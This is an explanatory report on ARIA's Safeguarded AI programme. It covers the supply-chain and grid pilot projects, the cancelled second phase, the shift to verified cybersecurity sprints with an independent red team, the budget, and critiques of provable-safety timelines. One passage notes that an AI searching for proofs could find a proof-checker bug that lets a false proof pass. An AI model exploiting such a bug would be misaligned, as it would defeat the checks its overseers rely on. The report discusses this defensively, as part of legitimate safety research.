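A suitable domain had to meet seven criteria. Four came more or less directly from the thesis: settled science, reasonably predictable behaviour, an existing method to compare against, and a potential value of billions of pounds. The problem also had to come in graded sizes, so that a team could start with, say, ten delivery vans and work up to a national fleet. Unreliability had to be a serious existing barrier to using AI in the domain. Finally, the team needed data free of systematic bias, or a good reason to think bias would not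 get into the model.

Dalrymple left out verified software. He thought a simplified gatekeeper would suit it very well, but AI researchers already believed that such work was possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change people's minds about something they doubted. The cybersecurity projects that later replaced TA3 are largely in verified software.

Dalrymple had moved this call from last to second so that users could shape the tools. It opened on 7 August 2024, a little later than the early summer date given in an earlier notice, which is copied in *ARIA Safeguarded AI* on the procurement site Stotles.

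### Two phases and nine teams

ARIA's tender notice, published the same day, described a first phase for studying customers' needs and a second that would give "significant funding" to an estimated two to four groups.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 10, possibly part-time | 2–4, full-time |
| Budget | £5.4m | £8.2m or £8.4m (the call gives both) |
| Timing | To the end of March 2026 | Selection in early 2026 |
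| Work | Interview users, find data, write models and test problems by hand | Build a proof of concept and then a deployable product, using ARIA's tools |

A second-phase team could have expected roughly £2m to £4m and about 21 months before the programme ended. It would have worked with prototypes for most of that time, since ARIA did not expect the finished backend until about September 2027. A grid operator or drug manufacturer would then have needed time to approve the product. Production use by 2028 was therefore unlikely even if ARIA had kept to its plan, and Dalrymple was right to call it a stretch.

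The first phase also began later than November or December 2024, when he had hoped to start. The energy project ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*. It took the full 15 months allowed and ended almost two months after the planned close of the phase.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* gives the number of teams as nine. ARIA's archive of old calls names the theory projects but none of the applications projects. Announcements from Oxford, the start-up HASH, the clinical-trials company Lindus Health (2025) and the University of York identify five of the nine teams.

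| Project | Lead | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| SAILS | HASH, with Oxford | Pharmaceutical supply chains |
| SAGEflex | Oxford | Batteries, heat pumps and similar devices on the electricity grid |
| BPAI | Oxford | Automated business processes |
| SAFER-ADS | York | Automated driving, in simulation only |
| Transforming clinical trial design | Lindus Health, with Oxford | Clinical trials |

If ARIA spent the whole £5.4m, the average award was £600,000. York received £460,000. Universities lead three of these five projects, and technology or service companies lead the other two. No grid operator, carmaker or drug manufacturer leads any of them, although companies of these kinds would eventually have to run the systems.

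### SAILS and the vaccine shipment

HASH, which sells a platform for combining company data, announced SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (April 2025). Pickering (2025) reported in *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* that HASH's researchers had interviewed more than 35 people by the end of that month. By the end of the year, they had held over 100 interviews with more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

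The interviews gave some support to the idea behind the programme. Planners often couldn't see why an AI tool had made a recommendation. They then repeated the analysis by hand even when the tool had a low error rate, so it added to their work. A proof certificate might help, but few planners wanted full automation soon, and they also wanted to understand and edit the recommendation, which a machine-checked proof doesn't necessarily make easier.

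HASH compiled a library of supply-chain processes and worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers to turn them into mathematical models. It uses an extended form of Petri net, in which a token can stand for a batch of vaccine and move between places such as a lorry, a warehouse and quarantine. The extension lets each token also carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature. HASH's founder Dei Vilkinsons writes in the programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch that these nets can represent almost any cyber-physical system. But the more a language can express, the harder it usually is to prove things in it.

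Vilkinsons gives the example of a delayed vaccine shipment that is getting too warm. The controller can continue the journey, pause in cold storage, change route, or send replacement stock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vaccine must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and that the container has reached 6°C and is warming by a quarter of a degree an hour. It has eight hours left. The world model gives the following estimates:

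| Option | Chance that the batch gets too warm | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 10% | None |
| Pause in cold storage | 1% | Arrives a day late |
| Take a cheaper route | 15% | Saves fuel |

One of HASH's safety rules forbids any intervention that raises the risk of overheating. The cheaper route breaks this rule, so the verifier rejects it however much money it saves. The controller can choose between the other two options by weighing waste, delay, cost and the risk of a shortage. If it continues and the batch overheats, a second rule keeps the batch from patients until somebody has assessed it.

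The clinic could still run out of vaccine. In Vilkinsons's example, a shortage is one of the costs to be minimised, so the controller can allow a higher risk of one to save money. Elsewhere, HASH counts the on-time supply of critical medicines as part of patient safety, which would make a limit on shortages part of the safety specification. A drug company would have to decide how to treat shortages before anyone could prove that a controller was safe. It would also have to replace "never" with a probability, and decide what to do about HASH's rule that the system must always detect overheating, which depends on the sensors as well as the controller.

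HASH had five other uses in mind, including choosing suppliers and planning factory capacity. HASH cites estimates that temperature problems cost the global drug industry over $35 billion a year. That figure easily meets ARIA's criterion of billions of pounds, but it overstates what verified AI would add, because better sensors and ordinary warning software could presumably prevent some of the losses.

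Much less is known about how this works in a real company. HASH's route to deployment has six steps, and AI starts to recommend actions only at the fifth. Before that, a company has to combine its data, write down how it makes decisions, set up monitoring and add predictions. Many companies are still near the beginning. Their data may be stuck on individual machines, their suppliers may refuse to share records, and much of their planners' reasoning is not written down. HASH built prototypes with synthetic data, but acknowledges that proper validation needs customers' own data.

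During 2025 HASH worked with companies to choose and scope pilots, and offered them its platform for free. Tests of feasibility and safety with multinational firms were planned for 2026, but no results appear to be public. SAILS has shown that people want a trustworthy system and that parts of the problem can be modelled, but it has not yet shown a controller with a safety guarantee working on a company's real shipments.

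### A thousand devices on a simulated grid

SAGEflex has published measurable results. PSAL Oxford, the power-systems laboratory that led the project, lists a training method called GradMAP among the project's main outputs on its page *ARIA SAGEflex*. GradMAP is meant for coordinating large numbers of household devices, which together could do the work of several power stations but are too numerous for one central computer to direct.

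*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test grid, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Every device had its own small neural network, which received only eight local readings, such as the electricity price and the local voltage, and could not communicate with the others. During training, a model of the grid's physics calculated how each device's power affected the voltage everywhere else. The training procedure penalised voltages outside the permitted range and adjusted the penalty according to the size of the violations. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation.

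The voltage limits were 5% above and below normal. On one test day, the worst reading was 8.6% above normal with devices trained without the voltage penalty, and just under 6% above normal with devices trained with it. The penalty removed about three quarters of the excess over the limit and added about 6% to the day's costs. Over a month of test days, the devices cost about 12% less to run than a naive baseline in which the batteries did nothing and the generators always ran at full power.

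These are good results for a learning method, but a verifier enforcing the 5% limit as a hard rule would have rejected the controller on that day's evidence alone. Zhou and colleagues measured performance in simulation and did not attempt to prove a bound. Bounding the voltages for every possible pattern of weather and demand while 1,000 devices act independently would be harder than dealing with the size of the neural networks. Their size is probably not the main obstacle, since all 1,000 together have only 16,000 hidden neurons.

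The team also planned to make its software work with ARIA's gatekeeper. The gatekeeper did not yet exist when the project ended, so the team could at most prepare for it.

### Why ARIA cancelled the second phase

ARIA announced in an undated notice that it would not go ahead with the second-phase call. The notice places the machine-learning decision of November 2025 "late last year", so it must be from 2026. It still uses the name TA3, which ARIA dropped in May, so it probably came out before then. The two cancellations were part of the same change of direction, but ARIA decided on them separately, a few months apart.

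ARIA's reason was that rapid AI progress had "falsified" its earlier hypothesis that companies might not release high-risk dual-use AI to the public. Dalrymple had thought that the most capable models might prove too dangerous to offer to the public as general chatbots, in which case their developers could have earned money by selling verified controllers instead. Under this original strategy, a successful controller in a drug supply chain or on a power grid would have shown developers that this could be a real business. Once companies were selling very capable models to everyone anyway, such a demonstration was much less likely to influence them.

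The argument is about strategy and doesn't imply that any of the nine projects had failed. "Falsifying" may also be slightly too strong. In July 2026 Dalrymple still thought it possible that the United States and China would agree to restrict the most capable models, and such a deal would bring back part of the original hypothesis.

The reason also applies to only one of TA3's two purposes. The planners HASH interviewed still could not trust AI with decisions that affect patients, and open access to better chatbots does not give them a safety guarantee. ARIA did not dispute this, but argued that the need for guaranteed tools was more acute and urgent in cybersecurity. That is a reasonable basis for choosing when the programme has less than two years left. ARIA made the choice while reviewing the rest of the programme after the machine-learning decision. That decision must have made it easier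 to drop the second phase, because the second-phase teams were going to use the machine-learning organisation's systems.

### What remains undelivered

The first phase produced interviews, models, test problems and simulated controllers, which is roughly what ARIA paid for. The second phase would have compared a verified system with a company's existing operations, turned it into a product and put it into use. By late 2026, none of the known projects had publicly reached even the comparison. The 2028 date for production use has not passed, but ARIA cancelled the funding meant to achieve it.

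ARIA has not ruled out an industrial demonstration. Its programme page still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the possible settings, alongside secure software and hardware. But ARIA now promises results in "one or several" of these settings, so a success in cybersecurity alone would fulfil the promise.

ARIA let all the first-phase projects finish and said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress, but it has not publicly named any. HASH is the most likely candidate. When ARIA (2026) interviewed Vilkinsons and HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, that June, the company was still working on pharmaceutical supply chains within the programme. Vilkinsons describes HASH as leading work under the new TA2 to apply the technology in real production settings. But HASH also has a separate role in designing the programme's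 interface, so its continued involvement does not prove that ARIA extended SAILS.

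## The 2026 plan: verified software and an end date of 2027

Ammann's May 2026 thesis addresses a different problem, which is that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. She wants to close this gap by having AI agents do most of the modelling and proving as well, and chose cybersecurity as the first use. The plan's only firm date is the end of 2027, when the programme finishes.

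Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Her example is an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, so the example supports "weeks" better than "months". Verification by people is still much slower. ARIA notes in its cybersecurity call that it took about 27 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 9,300 lines of code.

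Grids and supply chains remain in the plan as later uses, along with computer chips, medical devices and scientific models. Ammann expects a weaker kind of result for some scientific models. Nobody can prove that a climate model is correct, but it might be possible to prove that it is consistent.

The new technical areas depend on each other much less than the original three did. Under the 2024 plan, the applications teams needed ARIA's backend and the machine-learning organisation's systems before they could finish. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter to possible applicants, Ammann tells teams to use whatever AI and tools they can get, so a late modelling language would not delay them. But their success would be weak evidence that ARIA's own toolkit works, and Ammann says the programme has to deliver a working toolkit by 2027.

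She expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. The plan gives no dates for those.

### The change of director

Ammann took over from Dalrymple between January and May 2026. ARIA's announcement of the change is undated, but ARIA lists it above the 2026 notice that ended the industrial applications. The announcement also promised a thesis, which Ammann signed as director in May. According to ARIA, Dalrymple had decided to become Technical Advisor, and Ammann had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him as its Technical Specialist.

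The handover probably did not cause the change of direction, because ARIA seems to have made both cancellations before it. ARIA did not change the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives, and expected the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, already knew the field, having been first author of a paper on HACMS, an earlier US programme that built verified flight software.

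### Six weeks to build and one to attack

ARIA opened the £20m cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. Applications closed on 1 July, and the first projects were due to start on 1 September, less than 15 weeks after the call opened. ARIA had allowed at least nine months between the first call for the machine-learning organisation and the start of its research.

Ammann argues for proof because finding and patching bugs helps attackers about as much as defenders. Both sides can use the same AI models to find a bug, but defenders also have to install a fix on systems that can't easily be switched off. A proof could rule out a whole class of bugs at once. ARIA limits this claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to a computer, which excludes phishing, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers. It estimates that purely technical attacks cause 30–40% of losses from cybercrime, so even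 perfect proofs would leave most of those losses.

The call has two tracks. Blue teams build software components and prove that they have certain security properties. A single red team, which must be independent of them, tries to break the results. Everyone works in eight-week sprints:

- for six weeks, each blue team builds and verifies a component against a written specification and threat model;
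- for one week, the red team attacks it and records every successful attack so that others can reproduce it;
- for the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

The period from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 lasts 65 weeks. Eight sprints would barely fit, and ARIA also wants time for a workshop and a final showcase, so seven is more likely.

A blue team typically has two to four people. At the speed of the seL4 project, four people could verify about 160 lines of code in six weeks. The plan therefore depends almost entirely on AI finding the proofs, so ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. Over seven sprints, that would be up to £1.4m out of an award of £2.5m to £3.5m.

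The red team can watch the blue teams work throughout the six weeks. If a proof is valid, the red team has to look for a mistake in the specification, an attack that the threat model omits, or a flaw in software that the proof assumes is correct. The proof checker could also have a bug that lets a false proof through. An AI system searching for proofs at great speed may find such a bug, so ARIA invited teams to verify proof checkers.

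### Withdrawing a contractor's access

One of ARIA's example targets is the control plane of a private network, the software that decides which devices may connect to each other. In a network that uses WireGuard, a widely used method of making encrypted connections, each device holds a list of the devices it may connect to and their keys. The control plane, which is separate from WireGuard, works out these lists and sends them to the devices. ARIA suggests verifying the control plane and assuming that the encryption works.

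Suppose a water company gives a contractor's laptop access to one pump controller. The specification might say that no device's list may include another device unless the company's policy allows the connection. The team would then prove two statements:

- the condition holds when the company first sets up the network;
- if the condition holds before any permitted step, such as adding a device, changing a key or withdrawing access, it also holds afterwards.

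Together these show that the condition holds after any number of steps, on a network of any size. The program's behaviour follows from its code, so the proof needs no estimate of the weather or of what people will do. This makes software a much easier place to start than a power grid.

The specification can still be wrong. Suppose the company withdraws the contractor's access while the pump controller is out of contact with the control plane. The controller still holds the laptop's key, so it may accept connections from the laptop until it receives a new list. The team has to decide whether "withdrawn" means the control plane has changed the list or the controller has received it. If the team proves only that the control plane changed the list, the red team could exploit the delay without contradicting the proof. ARIA names access that continues after it is withdrawn as one of the attacks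 to consider.

In ARIA's example, a team working on SSH, the standard method of logging in to remote computers, could raise its goal from one sprint to the next. The team might start with the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in. It could then add the code that carries several sessions over one connection, and finally produce a complete server to replace existing ones.

### The eight funded projects

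By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22m. In May it had planned for three to six blue teams and a red team. ARIA says the targets include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The original call was for software components, but ARIA now says the work also covers hardware. ARIA's *Funded projects* has a separate section for the applications teams.

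It is unclear whether the eight include the red team. At the prices in the call, seven blue teams and a red team would cost £19.5m to £27.5m, and eight blue teams £20m to £28m, so £22m fits both. If the red team is separate, the total is probably £24m or £25m.

More projects also mean more work for the red team. ARIA told applicants for that role to expect three to five blue teams at once. With seven blue teams and seven sprints, the red team would have to run 49 tests on a budget of £2m to £3m, or about £50,000 per test. AI tools should help, but the red team would still have only a week to attack all seven systems.

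Projects that started on time have 15 months, and those that joined later have at least 10 under the terms of the call. All of them end in November 2027. ARIA's programme page doesn't report any results yet, but even the earliest teams had time to complete only one sprint by the start of December 2026.

ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can examine what they proved. The teams keep ownership of their software, but if a team has taken no steps towards deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may make it release the code or give up the commercial rights. That deadline falls around the end of November 2028, almost a year after the programme closes.

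### The rolling call and the firewall

ARIA reopened the competition to more blue teams on 4 September 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, gives 31 October as the first cut-off and 30 November as the date for notifying applicants. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may choose none in a given round.

ARIA's plan in May was to review late applications about once a month. The rounds are now quarterly, but the end date has not moved. A team that was accepted on 30 November and took the four weeks allowed for contracts could start in January 2027 and complete five sprints. A team from the next round would probably start around April, with about eight months left, below the 10-month minimum. ARIA would then have to accept shorter projects or let them run past November 2027.

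The call also changed the status of the verified firewall, which Dalrymple had named as the leading candidate for a demonstration when ARIA announced its change of plan in November 2025. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that checks its entries automatically, also lists formally verified firewalls for critical infrastructure as a focus. A firewall controls which traffic can enter or leave a network. A water company could install one in front of old pump controllers to protect them without replacing them, which would be practical for equipment that operators don't want to switch off.

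By May 2026 the firewall had become one possibility among many. The call mentions "verified network-boundary and remote-access components" as one way to protect critical infrastructure, but also invites work on operating systems, browsers, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. In SoTA Letters, Ammann still mentions network boundaries first but describes her suggestions as "examples, not a menu". One of the eight teams may be building a firewall, but ARIA no longer promises one, and the firewall never had a deadline.

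### A fixed date and a movable goal

Dalrymple's 2024 plan was supposed to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Ammann instead promises to keep "regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier" as AI improves. She also leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027. The sprints also have a fixed end date and a changing goal, which the team and ARIA choose again every eight weeks.

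The best argument for this is that ARIA's earlier forecasts of AI progress failed, so it cancelled two parts of the 2024 plan. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI models can complete grows by about 40% during a sprint and 18-fold over 15 months. A team that fixed its final target in September 2026 would have to guess what AI could do after most of that growth.

Verification is moving quickly too. In May, ARIA described proofs about compiled programs, the form of software that computers run, as part of a longer-term effort not yet feasible with existing tools. On 22 October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. If the sprints ran to schedule, the paper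 came out in the week when the first blue teams were choosing their second target. By then, a target that looked ambitious in May could well have looked modest, although the teams still have plenty to do because a library with a proven security property can contain other errors.

The argument against a movable goal is that a team can hardly miss it. Suppose a team tries to verify a complete SSH server, fails, and spends the next sprint on the code that reads incoming messages. Under a fixed plan, this would be a missed target followed by a smaller success, but under Ammann's plan ARIA could say that the team had found the current frontier. Both descriptions might be fair, but a taxpayer would learn only from the first that something had taken longer than expected.

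ARIA's criteria for success don't solve this problem. They include a precise specification, a realistic threat model, good performance under attack and a credible route to adoption, but they set no thresholds for the amount of verified code, the cost per line or the number of users. The published proofs will show what worked, and the red team's reports could reveal failures if ARIA publishes them.

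The plans differ less than they appear to, since Dalrymple had said that success in any one of the three original areas would be valuable. But the 2024 plan gave outsiders something definite to look for at the end. ARIA could restore some accountability, and keep most of the flexibility, by announcing each target before its sprint begins and reporting afterwards whether the team met it.

Nobody knows whether the end of 2027 is soon enough. Ammann compares the work to the repairs that programmers made before the year 2000, but they knew their deadline, and Ammann calls AI-enabled attacks "our millennium bug, minus the certainty of the date". The end of 2027 is when funding for Ammann's teams stops, and it has no particular connection to when the attacks will become serious.

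### The £59m

ARIA's programme page lists a single total of £59m, while the funding calls give a separate budget for each part. The planned sums below are the most that ARIA said it would spend.

| Part | Planned | Actual, as far as known |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £5.4m | 22 projects, including three Oxford awards worth £1.0m |
| Backend and interface | £14.2m | Total unknown |
| Sociotechnical integration | £4.4m | Total unknown |
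| Machine learning, first phase | £1m | Two probable awards worth £0.2m |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18m | £0; ARIA moved the money to tooling |
| Industrial applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams, including one award of £0.46m |
| Industrial applications, second phase | £8.2m or £8.4m | £0; cancelled |
| Cybersecurity, added in 2026 | £20m | £22m for eight projects |

The theory projects vary considerably in size. The University of Oxford lists its three awards as £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000. Anyone outside ARIA will find the last column hard to complete, because ARIA's procurement records don't sort awards by technical area.

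The original plan allocates £56.8m, excluding cybersecurity and using the higher figure for the second applications phase. That leaves £2.2m of the budget for other costs.

The 2026 plan exceeds the £59m budget by £11.4m. The parts of the original plan that went ahead had budgets totalling £30.4m, and ARIA says it moved another £18m to tooling, which brings the total to £48.4m. That leaves £10.6m for the cybersecurity projects, to which ARIA has committed £22m.

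ARIA may have spent only half of the £1m planned for the first machine-learning phase and dropped the £1m second phase of the sociotechnical work, which would cover about £1.5m of the gap. To cover the rest, it would have had to spend about a third less than planned on everything else that went ahead, a large but possible cut, or find money outside the £59m. The most likely explanation is that tooling received well under the full £18m and much of the remainder went to cybersecurity, which would make the figures add up. But this contradicts the May thesis, in which Ammann says that the £18m went to tooling.

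ARIA still advertises the rolling call as £20m for three to six teams. It has almost certainly carried that figure over from May, because £20m of new money would bring the total above £90m. Any new team would still need £2.5m to £3.5m from a budget that already appears to be overspent.

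## Whether proof could be ready in time: objections and evidence

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple acknowledged the common objection that quantitative safety guarantees were impossible, or that they "would take too long and not provide enough value" compared with using frontier models directly. At the time, a complete proof about a few thousand lines of code could take years of expert work. AI has since made proofs much faster to find, but it has helped less with the world model and the safety specification, where critics expected most of the trouble.

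### What verification cost before AI

The usual benchmark is the seL4 kernel. Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code always behaves as the specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and new research tools, which is close to ARIA's figure of 27 person-years. The proof covers 7,500 lines of C, or about 300 lines per person-year, but leaves out 600 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines that start the system. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of C it covers.

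The original proof also assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the compiled program matches the C code and that the kernel enforces its access rules.

Proofs of this kind have held up well. The seL4 project cites CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time to search for programs that it translated wrongly. By early 2011 they had found none for its development version, but had found some for every other compiler they tested.

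DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified much more code in its HACMS programme, which had three phases of 18 months each. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team with full access to the source code took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. HACMS researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software in 16 months, producing about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code. The red team attacked the new version for six weeks and could not break in.

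At seL4's rate, 80,000 lines would have taken about 270 person-years. The HACMS researchers avoided this by proving less about each line. They wrote much of the software in new programming languages that rule out common memory errors. They then proved that the whole system was free of such errors, that it ignored malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually get to the motors. These proofs don't show that the quadcopter will avoid hitting people. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct, and an attacker could still jam the radio.

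ARIA's cybersecurity teams have six weeks for each component, whereas the HACMS researchers had 16 months for a vehicle. Ammann takes HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack, but notes that proof effort has "historically scaled poorly with system size".

Better algorithms alone would not close that gap quickly. Many verification tools rely on SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Fisher and colleagues report an experiment that ran the winning solvers from ten years of competitions on the same computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. If human effort had fallen at the same rate, a project like seL4 would still have taken a person-year nine years later.

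### What a million neurons means

Kolly and Ségerie's figures for neural networks looked much more encouraging. The largest network researchers could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, doubling in size every four and a half months. But the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty unless we also know what the researchers proved.

Most of this work concerns a network's inputs and outputs. A typical result is that no tiny change to a given photograph's pixels will change the label an image classifier assigns it. Dalrymple pointed out that such properties don't amount to physical safety, because they don't refer to what happens in the world.

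The method behind the million-neuron figure, branch and bound, also works best on small ranges of input. Take a network with two neurons that computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output is at most 1, so a quick bound gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. The second neuron is off in the upper half and the first is off in the lower half, so y is at most 1 in both, and the proof is finished.

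In a large network, each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce over a million. If x had only ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, the second neuron would have been off throughout and the verifier would have had nothing to split. Similarly, a tiny change to one photograph leaves most neurons fixed on or off. A grid controller has to work in every season and during faults, so far more of its neurons can switch. Its actions also affect its next inputs, so the verifier has to follow the controller and the grid together over many steps.

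If the trend had continued, verifiers would have been handling networks of more than a billion neurons by 2026. Ammann was much more cautious that May. She wrote that finding an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. Her alternative is to train a second network to act as the certificate, much like a Lyapunov function that nobody could write by hand, and then check that it has the required properties. This makes the search easier, but the check still has to cover the controller's whole operating range.

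### The AI-written proofs of 2026

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and was the first complete proof of the theorem checked by computer. A single researcher directed the agents that wrote it.

The agents started from a proof that mathematicians had already written, so the result is better evidence of how fast AI can put a long argument into a form a computer can check than of how fast it can find a new argument. Nobody has written a comparable account of why a particular grid controller is safe. The theorem also had a precise statement that mathematicians already agreed on.

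The closest result on real software is Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries. Claude's security proofs covered compiled code, which the seL4 researchers dealt with only later. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while a security property covers only part of a library's behaviour. But Anthropic's work covers far more separate programs than the older projects did, and people had written the code without verification in mind, whereas the HACMS researchers first had to rewrite much of their quadcopter's software.

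These results support those who had forecast rapid progress in proof search, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who both later contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argued that AI would "soon" make provably safe systems technically feasible. They thought automated theorem proving was about where other areas of AI had been in 2014, just before machine learning transformed them. AI provers had gone from proving 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

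They also expected AI to break long proofs into parts. A blind search for a 40-step proof with two choices at each step covers about a trillion possibilities, while searching for two 20-step proofs covers about 2 million in total. Programs suit this method because programmers already divide them into small functions and can usually explain each one.

Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar forecast in 2024. They described an AI system that would translate the mathematical literature into formal language, try to prove the results, and learn from every success. They thought a full version "may be realizable in the coming years". Neither forecast included a date, so both were hard to prove wrong, but three years is a fair reading of "soon". Omohundro was more specific in a 2024 exchange with a critic, citing experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

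### How much time faster proofs save

As an invented example, suppose a ten-year plan allows five years for proofs, three for the world model and two for the specification, one after the other. If AI finds the proofs a hundred times faster, the plan still takes just over five years. Dalrymple never divided his own ten-year estimate into tasks, so nobody can calculate how much the advances of 2026 should shorten it.

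Faster proofs help somewhat with the other parts. They make it practical for teams to verify a controller again whenever they correct the model, and a failed proof may reveal a badly written rule. But this works only for things the model contains. If the modellers have left a gas pipeline out of their description of the grid, no proof attempt will reveal the omission.

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct "the two really hard steps". AI has since made rapid progress on both. People would still be in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

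They also planned to have an AI system extract the algorithm that a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, then verify the code instead of the network because code is easier to reason about. Tegmark described a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, automatically turned what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program added all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition, but no such definition exists for running a grid well.

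Tegmark and Omohundro saw a timing problem in their own plan. An AI system might have to be at least as capable as AGI before it could turn everything it knows into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that a separate AI system with access to the first system's internal workings could turn that knowledge into code earlier.

The proofs also face theoretical objections. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of an AI system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case. This may be limited evidence against a schedule, because SAT solvers also work on an NP-complete problem, and engineers use them every day on the many practical cases that are manageable. Developers can also design a controller to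 be easy to verify and discard it if the proof is too hard to find.

### Critics on the world model

Some of the doubts came from people who like formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supported it as part of a varied research portfolio but thought many papers "substantially over-claim". Dalrymple and colleagues had thanked him for feedback on their own paper.

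The reviewer who expected small prototypes of the open agency architecture to fail mainly doubted that a good enough world model was possible with realistic computing power, that anyone could prove the relevant properties, and that governments and companies would accept the cost. The reviewer found it very implausible that such a simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider.

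The reviewer's main example was a robot factory. The reviewer argued that AI systems must be able to safely design and run one to be even minimally useful, and that proving such a factory safe seemed infeasible. The proof would have to cover the machines, the staff and the deliveries, and arguably whatever the robots do after they are sold. It would be much easier to prove that no robot arm moves while someone is inside its safety cage, but factories can already ensure this with a simple lock on the gate.

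The reviewer also asked about household robots, which Dalrymple and colleagues list as an application. Their specification is that the robot should clean, tidy and fetch things while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and their world model covers different home layouts and the robot's limits. This describes the problem more than a solution, and they acknowledge that some of their examples are much more ambitious than others.

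Computers raise a similar problem. Another commenter on the 2023 explanation wanted a guarantee that a screen would correctly show which programs were running. An AI system might use an unknown security flaw to falsify the display, so the commenter asked whether the world model had to include every such flaw. A supporter suggested that the verifier could instead reject any action that might exploit one. That would be safe, but if the verifier can't distinguish harmless actions from dangerous ones, it will reject many useful actions. The reviewer agreed with the commenter and understood Dalrymple's plan to require verifying everything on the computer. The recent proofs about real software make that less far-fetched than it was in 2023, but it would still be a very large job.

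Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against short timescales in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain bugs would not make its landing software fail. They proved nothing about the parachute, the atmosphere or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

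Dickson's second example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data mapping a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

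One of the first replies to the essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had not proposed this. Their paper mentions machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and proving that it always does so requires no model of the human body. The reply is right about that proposal, but the paper also includes a more ambitious one, in which an AI system uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies to the second proposal, and a list of known pathogens would not stop someone from designing a new pathogen.

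Dickson also overstates the researchers' goal when he describes it as a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple's sample specification allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, and his co-authors accept upper bounds on probability too. Allowing some risk makes the proofs easier, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

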